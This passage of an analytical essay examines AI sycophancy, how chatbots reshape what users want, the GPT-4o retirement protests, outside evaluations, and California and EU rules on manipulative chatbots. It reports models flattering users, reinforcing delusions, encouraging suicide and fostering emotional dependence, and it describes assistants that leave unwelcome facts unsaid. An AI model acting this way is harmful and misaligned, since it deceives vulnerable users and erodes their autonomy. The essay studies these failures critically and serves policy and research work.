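Ruth's second set of marks illustrates the circularity objection, which is that a system that changes a person can also change how she later judges the change. Sunstein acknowledges this problem with the example of Mary, who prefers a cheap, basic health plan if a default rule puts her in it, but would prefer the expensive plan if the default put her in that one. She is content either way, so asking her can't show which default to choose. He also recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, in which a broken man discovers that he loves the dictator.

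Still, he thinks endorsement after the fact is useful, at least for ruling out changes that people resent. Where it leaves several options, he would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they are required to choose actively. Both suggestions take some of the decision away from the person concerned.

Appealing to meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, is still circular. Ashton and Franklin expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender could be designed to change meta-preferences too, and that nobody knows how hard this would be.

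The objection can rule out too much, however. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, used to enjoy phoning friends while driving, stopped after seeing some vivid warnings, and now can't imagine why anyone would do it. He approves of how his mind was changed, and few people would hold that against him. If endorsement counted for nothing whenever an influence had helped to produce it, nobody's endorsement of their own education would count. Users need some way to tell Jonathan's case from the one in Orwell.

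One option is to ask people what they want before they use the assistant. On the first evening Ruth had no attachment to the assistant, and she might have said she didn't want one. Her answer would have been free of its influence. But Jonathan, asked in advance, would have refused to give up his phone calls, so this method counts good changes as bad ones whenever people learn something they couldn't foresee. It also misses any change in something the person had no view on beforehand, as with Mary. And a developer would struggle to find many adults whom no assistant has influenced.

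Asking users about their preferences after a break from the system should help identify those that depend on daily contact. If Ruth spends two months without the assistant and no longer misses it, her earlier enthusiasm looks less like a settled preference. But some changes last without further contact, and some even grow. *Constructive Alignment* summarises research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Ruth was unsure about quitting her job. Once she has resigned, she has a strong motive to believe she was right, and two months away from the assistant may strengthen that belief. Missing the assistant would be ambiguous too, because people also miss good friends.

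Others would judge the process rather than the verdict. *Constructive Alignment* includes a condition that the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not grow. This would count against an assistant that, without any evidence, made Ruth more confident of finding work in a fortnight. It wouldn't catch an assistant that left her existing mistake uncorrected, because her error would not have grown. It also deliberately leaves out disagreements about values. Ruth could apply a broader test herself by asking whether she heard the other side, but she can't easily notice a consideration that never came up. An expert could check the log for her, but then the expert would be judging instead of Ruth.

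The remaining reply is to require endorsement from several points in time. *Constructive Alignment* mentions a version that uses a window of later moments instead of a single end date. Ruth's marks could look like this if one also counted her view in advance:

| When Ruth judges | Actual month | Alternative month | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, from a description | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Day 28 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
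| Day 90, after a two-month break | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The system passes if it is judged on day 28 alone. It fails if regret must stay within 2 on every occasion, because regret exceeded 2 on day 0. It passes if only the average must stay within 2, because the average is about 1.7. Ruth's answers don't determine which rule to use, so somebody else has to pick one.

The strictest rule has another drawback. *Constructive Alignment* discusses a similar criterion from earlier work on changing preferences, which allows only policies that every version of the person would judge at least as good as doing nothing. Doing nothing always qualifies, so in practice the criterion would often lead to inaction. Even a rule this strict would miss an influence that a person accepts in advance, enjoys at the time and always defends afterward, including one that works by keeping her ignorant.

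Using these checks together is better than relying on any one of them, because they fail in different cases. If Ruth welcomed a preference beforehand, formed it after hearing the case against it and kept it through a long break, there is good reason to think it is healthy. Many real preferences will pass some of these checks and fail others.

### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the default for the previous 451 days. Within hours, people were posting petitions and farewells on X under #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one user who wished for a chance to say goodbye and another who said losing the model without notice had hurt their business. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying customers.

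The dispute resumed in September, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered the warmth and customisation people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say whether that figure included people on free accounts. Developers kept some access through the API, the service that lets other software use the models.

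This time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o despite users' protests. Users had planned demonstrations at its offices in San Francisco and in other cities, with a "final wave" on 11 and 12 February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about the model's future. A petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, asked for a "Classic Mode" that would keep the model available indefinitely, and argued that users should keep the right to choose their model.

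*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is the fullest record of what people wanted, covering 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that made a specific claim, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. About 21% opposed changes to how the model behaved, including the switching, and 13% objected to portrayals of its users as addicted or deluded. Only 1% wanted compensation or another specific remedy. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far tested its reliability only on people's reasons, not their demands. They also cover only people who cared enough to use the hashtag.

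#### Attachment as a healthy preference

Many of the protesters' reasons would seem ordinary if they were about anything other than software. Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an established relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Lai read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found that 13% described depending on the model as a tool, often for creative work. These people had used GPT-4o, tried its successor and compared them, which is more than most people do before they call something a preference.

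They also passed several of the checks above. They endorsed the model while they had it and again when OpenAI took it away in August. Some were still posting after the retirement in February, although the numbers fell. They don't obviously fit the pattern Kirk and colleagues found, in which people want an AI more while liking it less, since they said they liked GPT-4o very much.

On this reading, the company behaved badly. In one post that Lai quotes, a user compares OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Lai found that 28% of posts mentioning a loss of choice also mentioned rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts mentioning a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or affection. For at least some protesters, the objection to being overruled was separate from their attachment.

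#### Attachment as a product of the design

The other reading is that if GPT-4o had learned to win approval, its training would produce people's devotion to it, so their protests can't show that it was good for them. OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o in April 2025 for flattering people. A later OpenAI statement about ChatGPT's safety listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in a since-deleted post and hoped that it would die soon.

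Two of the checks look weaker here. Nobody asked these users beforehand whether they wanted to become attached to a product that its owner could withdraw. The breaks are also hard to interpret, because someone who is still upset after six weeks may have lost something valuable or may be dependent on the product, and someone who stops posting may have recovered or given up.

A comparison of the models found differences that users could not see for themselves. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. An automated judge scored 2,100 replies. Average empathy was almost the same for all three models, between 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10. GPT-4o was worse at recognising a crisis, averaging 8.4 against 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, and it scored only 3.6 early in a conversation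 with a minor about self-harm. It was better at avoiding unsafe advice, at 9.7 against 9.3.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that the newer models had not lost their empathy, but their data do not support so strong a conclusion. They used their own product as the judge, the empathy scores were all near the top of the scale, and they instructed every model to be warm, which could hide a difference that people noticed in ChatGPT. They also tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest of its generation, rather than the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o in August. Their result on crises is more useful here. A person who felt that GPT-4o understood her could judge her own experience of it, but she could not judge the risk she was running, because she could not know how it would respond to a teenager in danger, or to her on a much worse night.

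Neither reading fits everyone who posted. A writer who had built a working routine around GPT-4o had a preference that would pass most tests for a healthy one. Another user told OpenAI that the model had saved them from anxiety and depression and was their "everything". The model may have been helping this user, making them dependent, or both, and a public post can't show which. OpenAI had far more evidence in its logs, but it also had a stake in the answer because it was trying to retire the model.

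What the company owed these people is partly a separate question from whether their attachment to GPT-4o was healthy. A café's regulars can have a healthy liking for it and still have no right to keep it open, while someone with an unhealthy dependence may need more warning than anyone else. The demands for proper notice and an honest explanation were therefore reasonable either way. The case for keeping GPT-4o indefinitely depends much more on whether the attachment was good for them. Their own testimony is important evidence on that question, but it can't be the only evidence.

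## The case for independent reviewers

Both OpenAI and the protesters had a stake in whether attachment to GPT-4o counted as healthy. An independent reviewer would have had less at stake. A university department, for example, earns nothing when a user comes back for another evening, so it can treat the twentieth visit as a possible warning sign more easily than a company that charges for usage can.

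Outsiders can also give every product the same test. Anthropic measured its sycophancy rate of 9% with its own classifier on its own conversations, so nobody can usefully compare it with a figure from OpenAI or Google. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published a single evaluation of 77 model variants from several companies.

Outsiders are also freer to publish results that a company would dislike. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' replies to a deluded user. It gave xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast the highest risk score and quoted a reply in which the model encouraged suicide.

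In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, compares chatbots with food. AI developers largely set their own safety tests, whereas European Union law defines what "safe" means for food, and national authorities audit businesses and take samples. The comparison is persuasive about who should do the testing. It is less persuasive about the standard, because researchers lack the broad agreement on what counts as sycophancy that food laboratories have on what counts as salmonella.

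### What the experts agree on

The best evidence of that disagreement comes from a literature review and expert survey that Ye and colleagues published in May 2026. They reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy and sorted the behaviours in them along two dimensions. The first is whether the assistant defers to the user's position, such as a claim or an opinion, or to the user as a person. The second is whether it does so explicitly, or implicitly through framing, omission or tone. The table shows how many papers covered each kind of behaviour, and a paper could count in several cells.

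| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

If the assistant agreed that Ruth would find work within two weeks, it would be deferring explicitly to a checkable claim. If it gave her only the reasons in favour of quitting, it would be deferring implicitly to an opinion. Telling her she was brilliant would be explicit praise, while holding back criticism to spare her feelings would be implicit praise. Researchers have mostly studied explicit deference to checkable claims, probably because it is the easiest to score. A reviewer who relied on the most common tests would therefore learn a lot about how an assistant handles facts, but very little about whether it flatters Ruth or gives her one-sided advice.

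Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). All the experts had published on sycophancy or a related subject, and 47 had written one of the papers under review. Of the 106, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They gave the highest average rating to abandoning a correct answer after the user pushes back.

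Explicitness made almost no difference for behaviour towards a user's position, where explicit forms averaged 1.13 and implicit forms 1.20. It made a large difference for behaviour towards the user as a person, where explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit forms 0.14. Experts rated unwarranted praise at 1.74 and language that conveys deference at 0.21, which is close to neutral.

Reviewers who followed these averages would probably object if the assistant gave Ruth only the reasons for quitting, but they might well approve of one that noticed weaknesses in her job application and kept quiet to protect her feelings. Either omission could leave her with a false idea of her prospects.

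### How many experts a panel would need

Individual experts also differed more than the averages show. Ye and colleagues measured this with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the behaviours themselves. It would be 1 if all the experts gave the same ratings. For a single expert it was .184 (95% confidence interval .117 to .312), so more than four-fifths of the variation came from other sources, such as how strict an expert was in general or how she felt about a particular behaviour.

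The figure for the average of all 106 experts was .960, because individual quirks largely cancel out in a big group. Another 106 experts of the same kind would rank the behaviours nearly the same way. But no one will convene a panel that large every time a company updates a chatbot.

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates what a smaller panel could achieve. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

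R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .184, a panel of five has a reliability of .92 / 1.736, or about .53, and a panel of ten reaches about .69. Reaching .80, a common target for important judgments, would take 18 experts. Ye and colleagues did not calculate these figures, which follow from the survey's r if the panel's members resemble the surveyed experts and rate independently. The figures are also rough, because the number of experts needed to reach .80 ranges from 9 to 31 across the confidence interval.

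A panel could do better with training. Nicholls and colleagues had three coders practise on 32 sample replies, discuss their differences and settle the definitions. On 40 replies that all three then scored, the single-rater figure was .86. They were judging narrower questions, such as whether a reply accepted a delusional premise as true, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a few people can be consistent when they have exact written instructions, though whoever writes those instructions makes much of the decision.

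Agreement among judges does not show that they are right. If 18 experts had all learned the subject from papers about factual errors, they might all overlook quiet deference, and readers could mistake that shared oversight for a finding. The surveyed experts were mostly academics (84%) and mostly in the United States (68%), and they rated brief descriptions of behaviour rather than its effects on anyone. Their average rating is good evidence of what researchers mean by sycophancy, but much weaker evidence of which behaviours would have left Ruth worse off.

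### What outside testers have found

Despite these disagreements, outsiders have produced fairly consistent results on one severe form of the problem, the reinforcement of delusions. Nicholls and colleagues, mainly at the City University of New York and King's College London, began with a ChatGPT conversation in which a researcher posed as Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually became convinced that he lived in a computer simulation. By the end of 116 turns, the model, GPT-5.0 Instant, had adopted the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee record evidence for his theory.

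The team then gave this conversation to five other models so that each treated the earlier replies as its own. They followed it with test messages, including one in which Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Each model answered 12 of these messages under three conditions (with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with the whole conversation) and 4 more with the whole conversation only. Coders who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as adding to the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it.

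GPT-4o averaged 1.51 for risk and 0.37 for safety. GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI released in December 2025, averaged 0.12 for risk and 2.35 for safety. The difference grew with the length of the history. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after the first 50 turns. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 declined and instead drafted a letter telling them he was not okay and needed support.

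This is good evidence that a long conversation doesn't necessarily worsen a model's judgment, and that testers who send only single messages can miss most of the difference between two models. But it rests on one invented user, and the team usually collected only one reply for each combination of model, message and history. They also tested the original GPT-4o of May 2024, so the scores don't apply to the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew a year later.

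Nicholls and colleagues use "sycophancy" only for praise, which they scored separately and which did not consistently rise and fall with risk. GPT-4o scored a fairly mild 1.00 out of 3 for praise. Someone who counts agreement with a false belief as sycophancy would say the model was extremely sycophantic towards Lee, while someone who counts only flattery could cite the same replies to say it was not.

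Transluce's evaluation was much larger, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It measured 14 behaviours in models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of the simulated chats, though that maximum may not be typical. Newer models did much better when a user was obviously in crisis. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, says Transluce found one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, but it gives no rates for the model.

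According to Axios' *Study* (2026), most of the newer models were still too willing to help with requests that looked like ordinary tasks, such as farewell notes or fiction about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A reply might recommend professional help and also supply the note, so a tester who checked only for a helpline number would have passed the reply.

*DelusionEval* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, another of OpenAI's newer models, in more detail. The rate of attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas fell from 45.1% for GPT-4o to 6.7% for GPT-5.4, while the rate of positive affirmation fell much less, from 88.6% to 61.7%. Some of that affirmation may have been appropriate, since people who are upset often need some. But Ruth received mostly affirmation, and on that measure the newer model looks less different from the old one.

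Ruth isn't deluded or in crisis, which limits what we can conclude about her from these results. Reviewers had good reason to start with cases in which people might die, but a model could reliably recognise psychosis and still tell a tired accountant that her savings will probably last.

### The access problem

To review Ruth's month properly, someone would have to see her conversations with the chatbot. Researchers can study a social network partly from the outside, by collecting what it shows to people with public profiles. But as Belli points out, only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot.

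Most outside testers therefore write their own prompts and send them through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares that method with testing ChatGPT in its ordinary chat interface and reports large differences. Tests in the chat interface confirmed that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, though ChatGPT-5 still behaved badly at substantial rates. The same API endpoint also gave contrasting results within two months. A reviewer's findings might therefore not apply to the product Ruth uses, or to the model she will be using by the time anyone reads them. Nicholls and colleagues collected their replies through an API on a single day, so the same caution applies to their scores.

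#### Data donation

Users can give researchers their own chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 people, in 4,761 conversations. Such logs provide evidence that a simulation can't, including how a real person's beliefs and requests developed over months. If Ruth donated hers, a reviewer could check whether the assistant ever raised the subject of money.

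Donation is slow, however, and the people who volunteer are not typical. These 19 had reported harm, so researchers cannot use their logs to estimate how common such harm is. Nor can they use the logs to compare models, because 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and only 11.8% with GPT-5. Ruth would be unlikely to donate her logs while she was still fond of the assistant. If it had changed what she wanted, she might see no reason to report it.

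#### Queries that the company runs

A company can instead search its own records on an outsider's behalf and hand over only the results. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this for Transluce. They scanned users' chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users talk more like real people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differed from their APIs.

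A reviewer could use the same arrangement to measure frequency. For example, she could ask a company to find conversations in which someone talks on several evenings about quitting a job, and to count how often the assistant mentions a reason to stay. The count would cover contented users as well as unhappy ones, and no outsider would read what Ruth typed. But the reviewer would have to trust the company to run the search as specified, and the count would leave out any polite omissions that the company's classifier missed. She could reduce that risk by writing the search herself and having a third party check the code and a sample of the results.

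The company could also refuse. Belli gives several examples from social media. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut down its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024.

Companies can attach conditions to the access they grant. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it material that the public doesn't get, including the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR published. METR disclosed this condition, and there is no sign that OpenAI used it to suppress a finding. The condition still weakens the claim that outsiders can publish whatever they find, because the reviewers with the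 best access may be the least free to do so. Nicholls and colleagues could publish without anyone's approval, but they had no access to real conversations.

#### A legal right of access

Legislators could stop companies from withdrawing access at will. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives researchers a right to public and private data for studying systemic risks. Belli, who worked on that process in 2024, thinks access to chatbot data is still largely voluntary. He argues that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 depend mainly on what companies assess and disclose about themselves.

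A similar right for chatbots could let an approved reviewer draw a random sample of conversations from every large provider and apply the same codebook to all of them. She could then say how common a behaviour was and which company's product showed it most, and an embarrassed company couldn't end her access. But this would put users' privacy at risk. People tell chatbots things they would never post on a public profile, and removing Ruth's name would do little to disguise an accountant who complains every night about the same building firm. Her brother and her manager also appear in the log, and neither agreed to that. A workable law would probably make reviewers analyse the data in a secure environment and take away only totals.

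These routes suit different questions. Logs donated with a person's consent are better than a random sample for reading a month of her use closely. For measuring how often a pattern occurs, having the company run a query is the quickest method, and a legal right of access is the most trustworthy. It seems sensible to use donated logs to find out what to look for and the other two routes to learn how often it happens.

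### Who vouches for the reviewers

Reviewers who don't depend on a developer's revenue can still have conflicts of interest. A reviewer who relies on a company for data has a reason to stay on good terms with it. One who relies on donors or press coverage may prefer an alarming result to a dull one. If developers can choose and pay their own reviewers, lenient reviewers will presumably get more work.

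California's governor signed two relevant bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers could then have used their certification as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. This would have given the state a say in who reviews developers, but also given developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. Much would have depended on how strictly the Attorney General supervised the certifiers.

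The 2025 text of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency, set rules on their independence and let people report misconduct. These measures would help with an auditor who hid a conflict of interest, but would do less about honest disagreement. If single experts agree as weakly as Ye and colleagues found, two enrolled auditors could examine the same assistant and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was sycophantic. Legislators revised both bills, so the 2025 texts are a better guide to the approach than to the exact duties now in force.

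Neither of those texts mentioned sycophancy. SB 813 did list malign persuasion, along with cyberattacks and weapons, among the serious risks that certifiers were to address. This might cover an assistant built to manipulate people, but applying it to one that agrees with Ruth because earlier raters liked agreement would be a stretch. The legal defence was similarly narrow. It could have mattered in a lawsuit over a death that followed months of delusional conversation, but Ruth's harm would be an empty savings account and a changed opinion of her brother, and neither is obviously personal injury or property damage.

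AB 1405 set terms for auditors but did not require any company to undergo an audit. It would affect sycophancy only if another law required, or a developer chose, an audit that examined it. That would most likely be an audit of a companion chatbot under Adam's Law, another California measure. Even then, someone would have to decide whether the auditor should look for flattery, false agreement or tactful omissions.

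## The case for public rules

Auditors need a standard, and so far each developer has written its own. A legislature can write one that binds every company, including those that would never have adopted it. An honest assistant may lose customers to a flattering one, but most of that risk disappears if every company has to meet the same standard. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a California bill on chatbots and children, quotes researchers who think companies have had little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users like it and it keeps them engaged.

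Public rules can also protect people who can't protect themselves. The case for letting users judge depends on users being able to choose settings in advance, review a month of conversations and notice that something went wrong. Few 12-year-olds could do that, and their parents rarely see the conversations. Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing social conversation, and 11% use them daily, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a later analysis of the same bill.

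Voters can remove the people who make public rules, but nobody outside OpenAI can vote on its Model Spec. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots in California. Voters would have decided whether to pass it, but the sponsors had written the text, and a coalition of child-safety and civil-society groups objected. The sponsors put the measure on hold, and legislators took up the subject in SB 1119 and a parallel bill. Lobbyists and campaigners then argued over successive drafts in public. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

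Voters' control over public rules is fairly weak in practice, since few people will choose a senator based on her position on AI flattery. But customers have even less control over a company's rules, because they can only stop using the product.

### Vagueness, speech and paternalism

A rule broad enough to cover subtle manipulation is hard to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote to legislators on behalf of several trade associations about the parallel bill, AB 2023, which used the same definitions (CalChamber, 2026). It warned that developers, auditors, regulators and courts could disagree about what counted as excessive sycophancy. These businesses had an interest in weaker rules, but the expert survey described earlier supports their warning, because individual experts agreed only weakly with one another.

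Companies that can't tell what the law prohibits may also avoid things it allows. CalChamber gave the example of a chatbot that tells an anxious student, "I'm here if you want to keep talking." A prosecutor might say this encourages further use, so a cautious company might remove it, even though nobody would mind a school counsellor saying the same thing.

In the United States, such a rule also has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told legislators that banning excessive sycophancy would invite censorship. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagreed. They cited Sunstein, who argues that an AI system, like a toaster, has no right to free speech. They also cited a 2024 Supreme Court case in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection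 may weaken as a system's output becomes less connected to human choice.

Oddly, Barrett's suggestion would give a company that deliberately designed an AI to flatter a better claim to protection than a company whose AI became flattering by accident, through training on users' ratings. Only the first company would have made a human choice about what its product should express. Sunstein also accepts that restrictions on an AI's speech can violate people's rights, which might include the rights of an adult who wants to hear compliments.

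The committee's staff also replied that the bill mostly covered abhorrent content that an adult could be held legally liable for saying to a child. That is true of encouraging self-harm, but an adult can't be sued for overpraising a child's drawings.

In every country, public rules face the objection that the state would be judging what people should want. Sugden criticizes experts who assume that other people's tastes are mistakes, and his criticism applies at least as well to legislators. A government could also abuse this power in ways a company could not, for example by treating sympathy for an opposition party as a distorted preference. And if a legislature gets a rule wrong, every company has to follow it. Legislators can reduce this danger by restricting particular methods of influence without judging what people want.

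### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has prohibited some kinds of AI manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act covers anyone who sells, deploys or uses a system that meets several conditions, and a regulator has to establish all of them. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, published the same month, explain how it interprets the conditions.

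Suppose a man named Daniel lives alone and uses a companion chatbot that tells him every evening that he is funnier and more perceptive than his coworkers. In January he uses it for 20 minutes a day. By June he uses it for three hours a day and has stopped going to his chess club.

The first condition is that the technique must be subliminal, meaning that it works below conscious awareness, or else purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Daniel can read every compliment, so nothing is subliminal, but insincere praise may well be deceptive. Under the Commission's guidelines, "purposefully" is broad enough to include systems that pick up manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, whether from their training data or because such techniques get better ratings from people. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the prohibition.

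The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Because an effect is enough, a regulator needn't prove that the company meant to keep Daniel talking. Going from 20 minutes to three hours is a large change, but the regulator would have to show that flattery caused it, rather than loneliness that spring.

The system must have caused the distortion by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. This is probably the hardest condition to meet in Daniel's case. He knows he is talking to software and how long he spends on it, but he may not know that it would have praised almost anyone the same way. A regulator would have to argue that this gap in his knowledge was serious enough to meet the condition.

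Daniel must also have made a decision that he wouldn't otherwise have made. He came to spend three hours a day with a chatbot by deciding several hundred times to carry on a little longer, without ever deciding to spend that much time on it. Giving up the chess club was a clearer decision, so a regulator would probably build the case around that.

Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be psychological or financial as well as physical, and it can build up over time. Three hours of enjoyable conversation would hardly qualify by itself, but losing his friends and becoming depressed might.

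#### Why preferences get less protection

These conditions protect what Daniel does and how he decides, but they protect what he wants only indirectly. Suppose he still went to chess every Tuesday but now spent the evening wishing he were at home with the app. His preferences would have changed, but a regulator would have no distorted behaviour to cite.

A thorough change of preference might even help the company. If Daniel would now rather spend time with the chatbot than with anyone else, his choice to open the app each evening looks like an informed decision, and he would say so if the company asked.

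Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman proposed a remedy in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), while the Act was still being negotiated. They urged legislators to expand "behaviour" to include "preferences", because each influences the other, but the final text refers only to behaviour. Their amendment would have helped a regulator act on Daniel's Tuesday evenings before he gave up the club, but it would not have been enough on its own, because the later conditions still require a decision and a harm. They also proposed defining an informed decision partly by the absence of manipulation, which brings back the circularity described at the start.

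Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired decision. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness, even though it sounds like such a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely whatever their social or economic position. They leave cases involving loneliness to Article 5(1)(a).

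A company that breaches either prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Daniel could complain to a national authority, but the Act itself gives him no right to sue for damages.

### How California changed its definition

California's legislators came closer to regulating preferences, then moved away again. In March 2026, the bill SB 1119 required companies to prevent "overly sycophantic" responses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. By 25 June, the bill defined a response as "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires for "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A response was "excessively sycophantic" if it went so far that it would probably substantially damage the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Companies had to prevent only excessively sycophantic responses.

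The bill's definition of sycophancy was close to a legal test for preference manipulation. It specified what the chatbot acted on (a person's desires), what the company gained (engagement) and what the person lost (autonomy). Unlike researchers' usual idea of sycophancy, it left out beliefs. A chatbot that agreed with a child's wrong geography answer would not have been sycophantic under the bill unless it also validated something the child wanted.

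The second step came from California's privacy law, which uses almost the same words to define a dark pattern, an interface that tricks or pressures people into a choice. In a 2025 letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general had also described sycophantic outputs as dark patterns. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a conversation has no plain version that everyone would accept as neutral to test it against. When a company hides its "cancel" button, by contrast, an investigator can test the page against a plain one and count how many people cancel.

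CalChamber objected that the definition did not distinguish impaired autonomy from ordinary personalisation, in which a system responds to a user's stated preferences. It also called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and suggested a more favourable term, "preference-driven engagement". Its more serious proposal was to prohibit "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. In its analysis of 1 July, the Assembly committee advised the bill's author to consider clarifying the definition.

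Both terms then disappeared. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. This is weaker than a ban, since one excessively flattering reply would not break the law if the company had taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

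The bill's history in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists amendments on 17 and 28 August but gives no reasons for them. The complaint about vagueness is the most likely reason, because the new wording does roughly what CalChamber had asked. Pressure from two children's groups may also have contributed. They wanted the bill to follow one that New York's legislature had recently passed, and the committee thought this would answer requests for a clear prohibition on simulated intimacy. The final text includes several such rules that the committee's summary of the June version does not mention. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

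#### What each wording makes easier to prove

Suppose Nora, who is 14, shows a companion chatbot a rough sketch and it calls her one of the most gifted artists of her generation. Under the final wording, a prosecutor can start from the conversation and compare the praise with the drawing, without evidence of the company's motives or Nora's state of mind. The prosecutor still needs a baseline, because an art teacher, a grandmother and a rival chatbot would all praise the sketch differently, but a jury could probably make that comparison.

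The prosecutor must then show that the company failed to take reasonable measures. This is harder, because the company holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested the chatbot and whether it acted on what it found.

Under the June wording, she would first have had to show that the praise validated a preference or desire, which is doubtful for a compliment about a drawing. She would then have needed internal documents or experiments to establish that the main purpose or effect of the praise was to optimise engagement. She would also have had to show that it was likely to impair Nora's autonomy, which requires some view of what Nora would have chosen otherwise.

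The June wording was better for cases without praise. If Nora says she would rather stay in than see her friends, and the chatbot replies that staying in sounds perfect, it has validated a desire without flattering her. A prosecutor with good evidence about engagement could have used the June definition here, but the final rule on flattery doesn't apply. The prosecutor would have to use another rule, such as the one on encouraging emotional reliance, and a single agreeable sentence may not be enough to break that rule.

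Legislators therefore gave up some coverage to get a rule that courts can apply. The surveyed experts do at least regard the behaviour the legislators chose as sycophantic. But researchers have studied it much less than factual agreement, so companies and auditors will have fewer established tests to use.

### What Adam's Law requires

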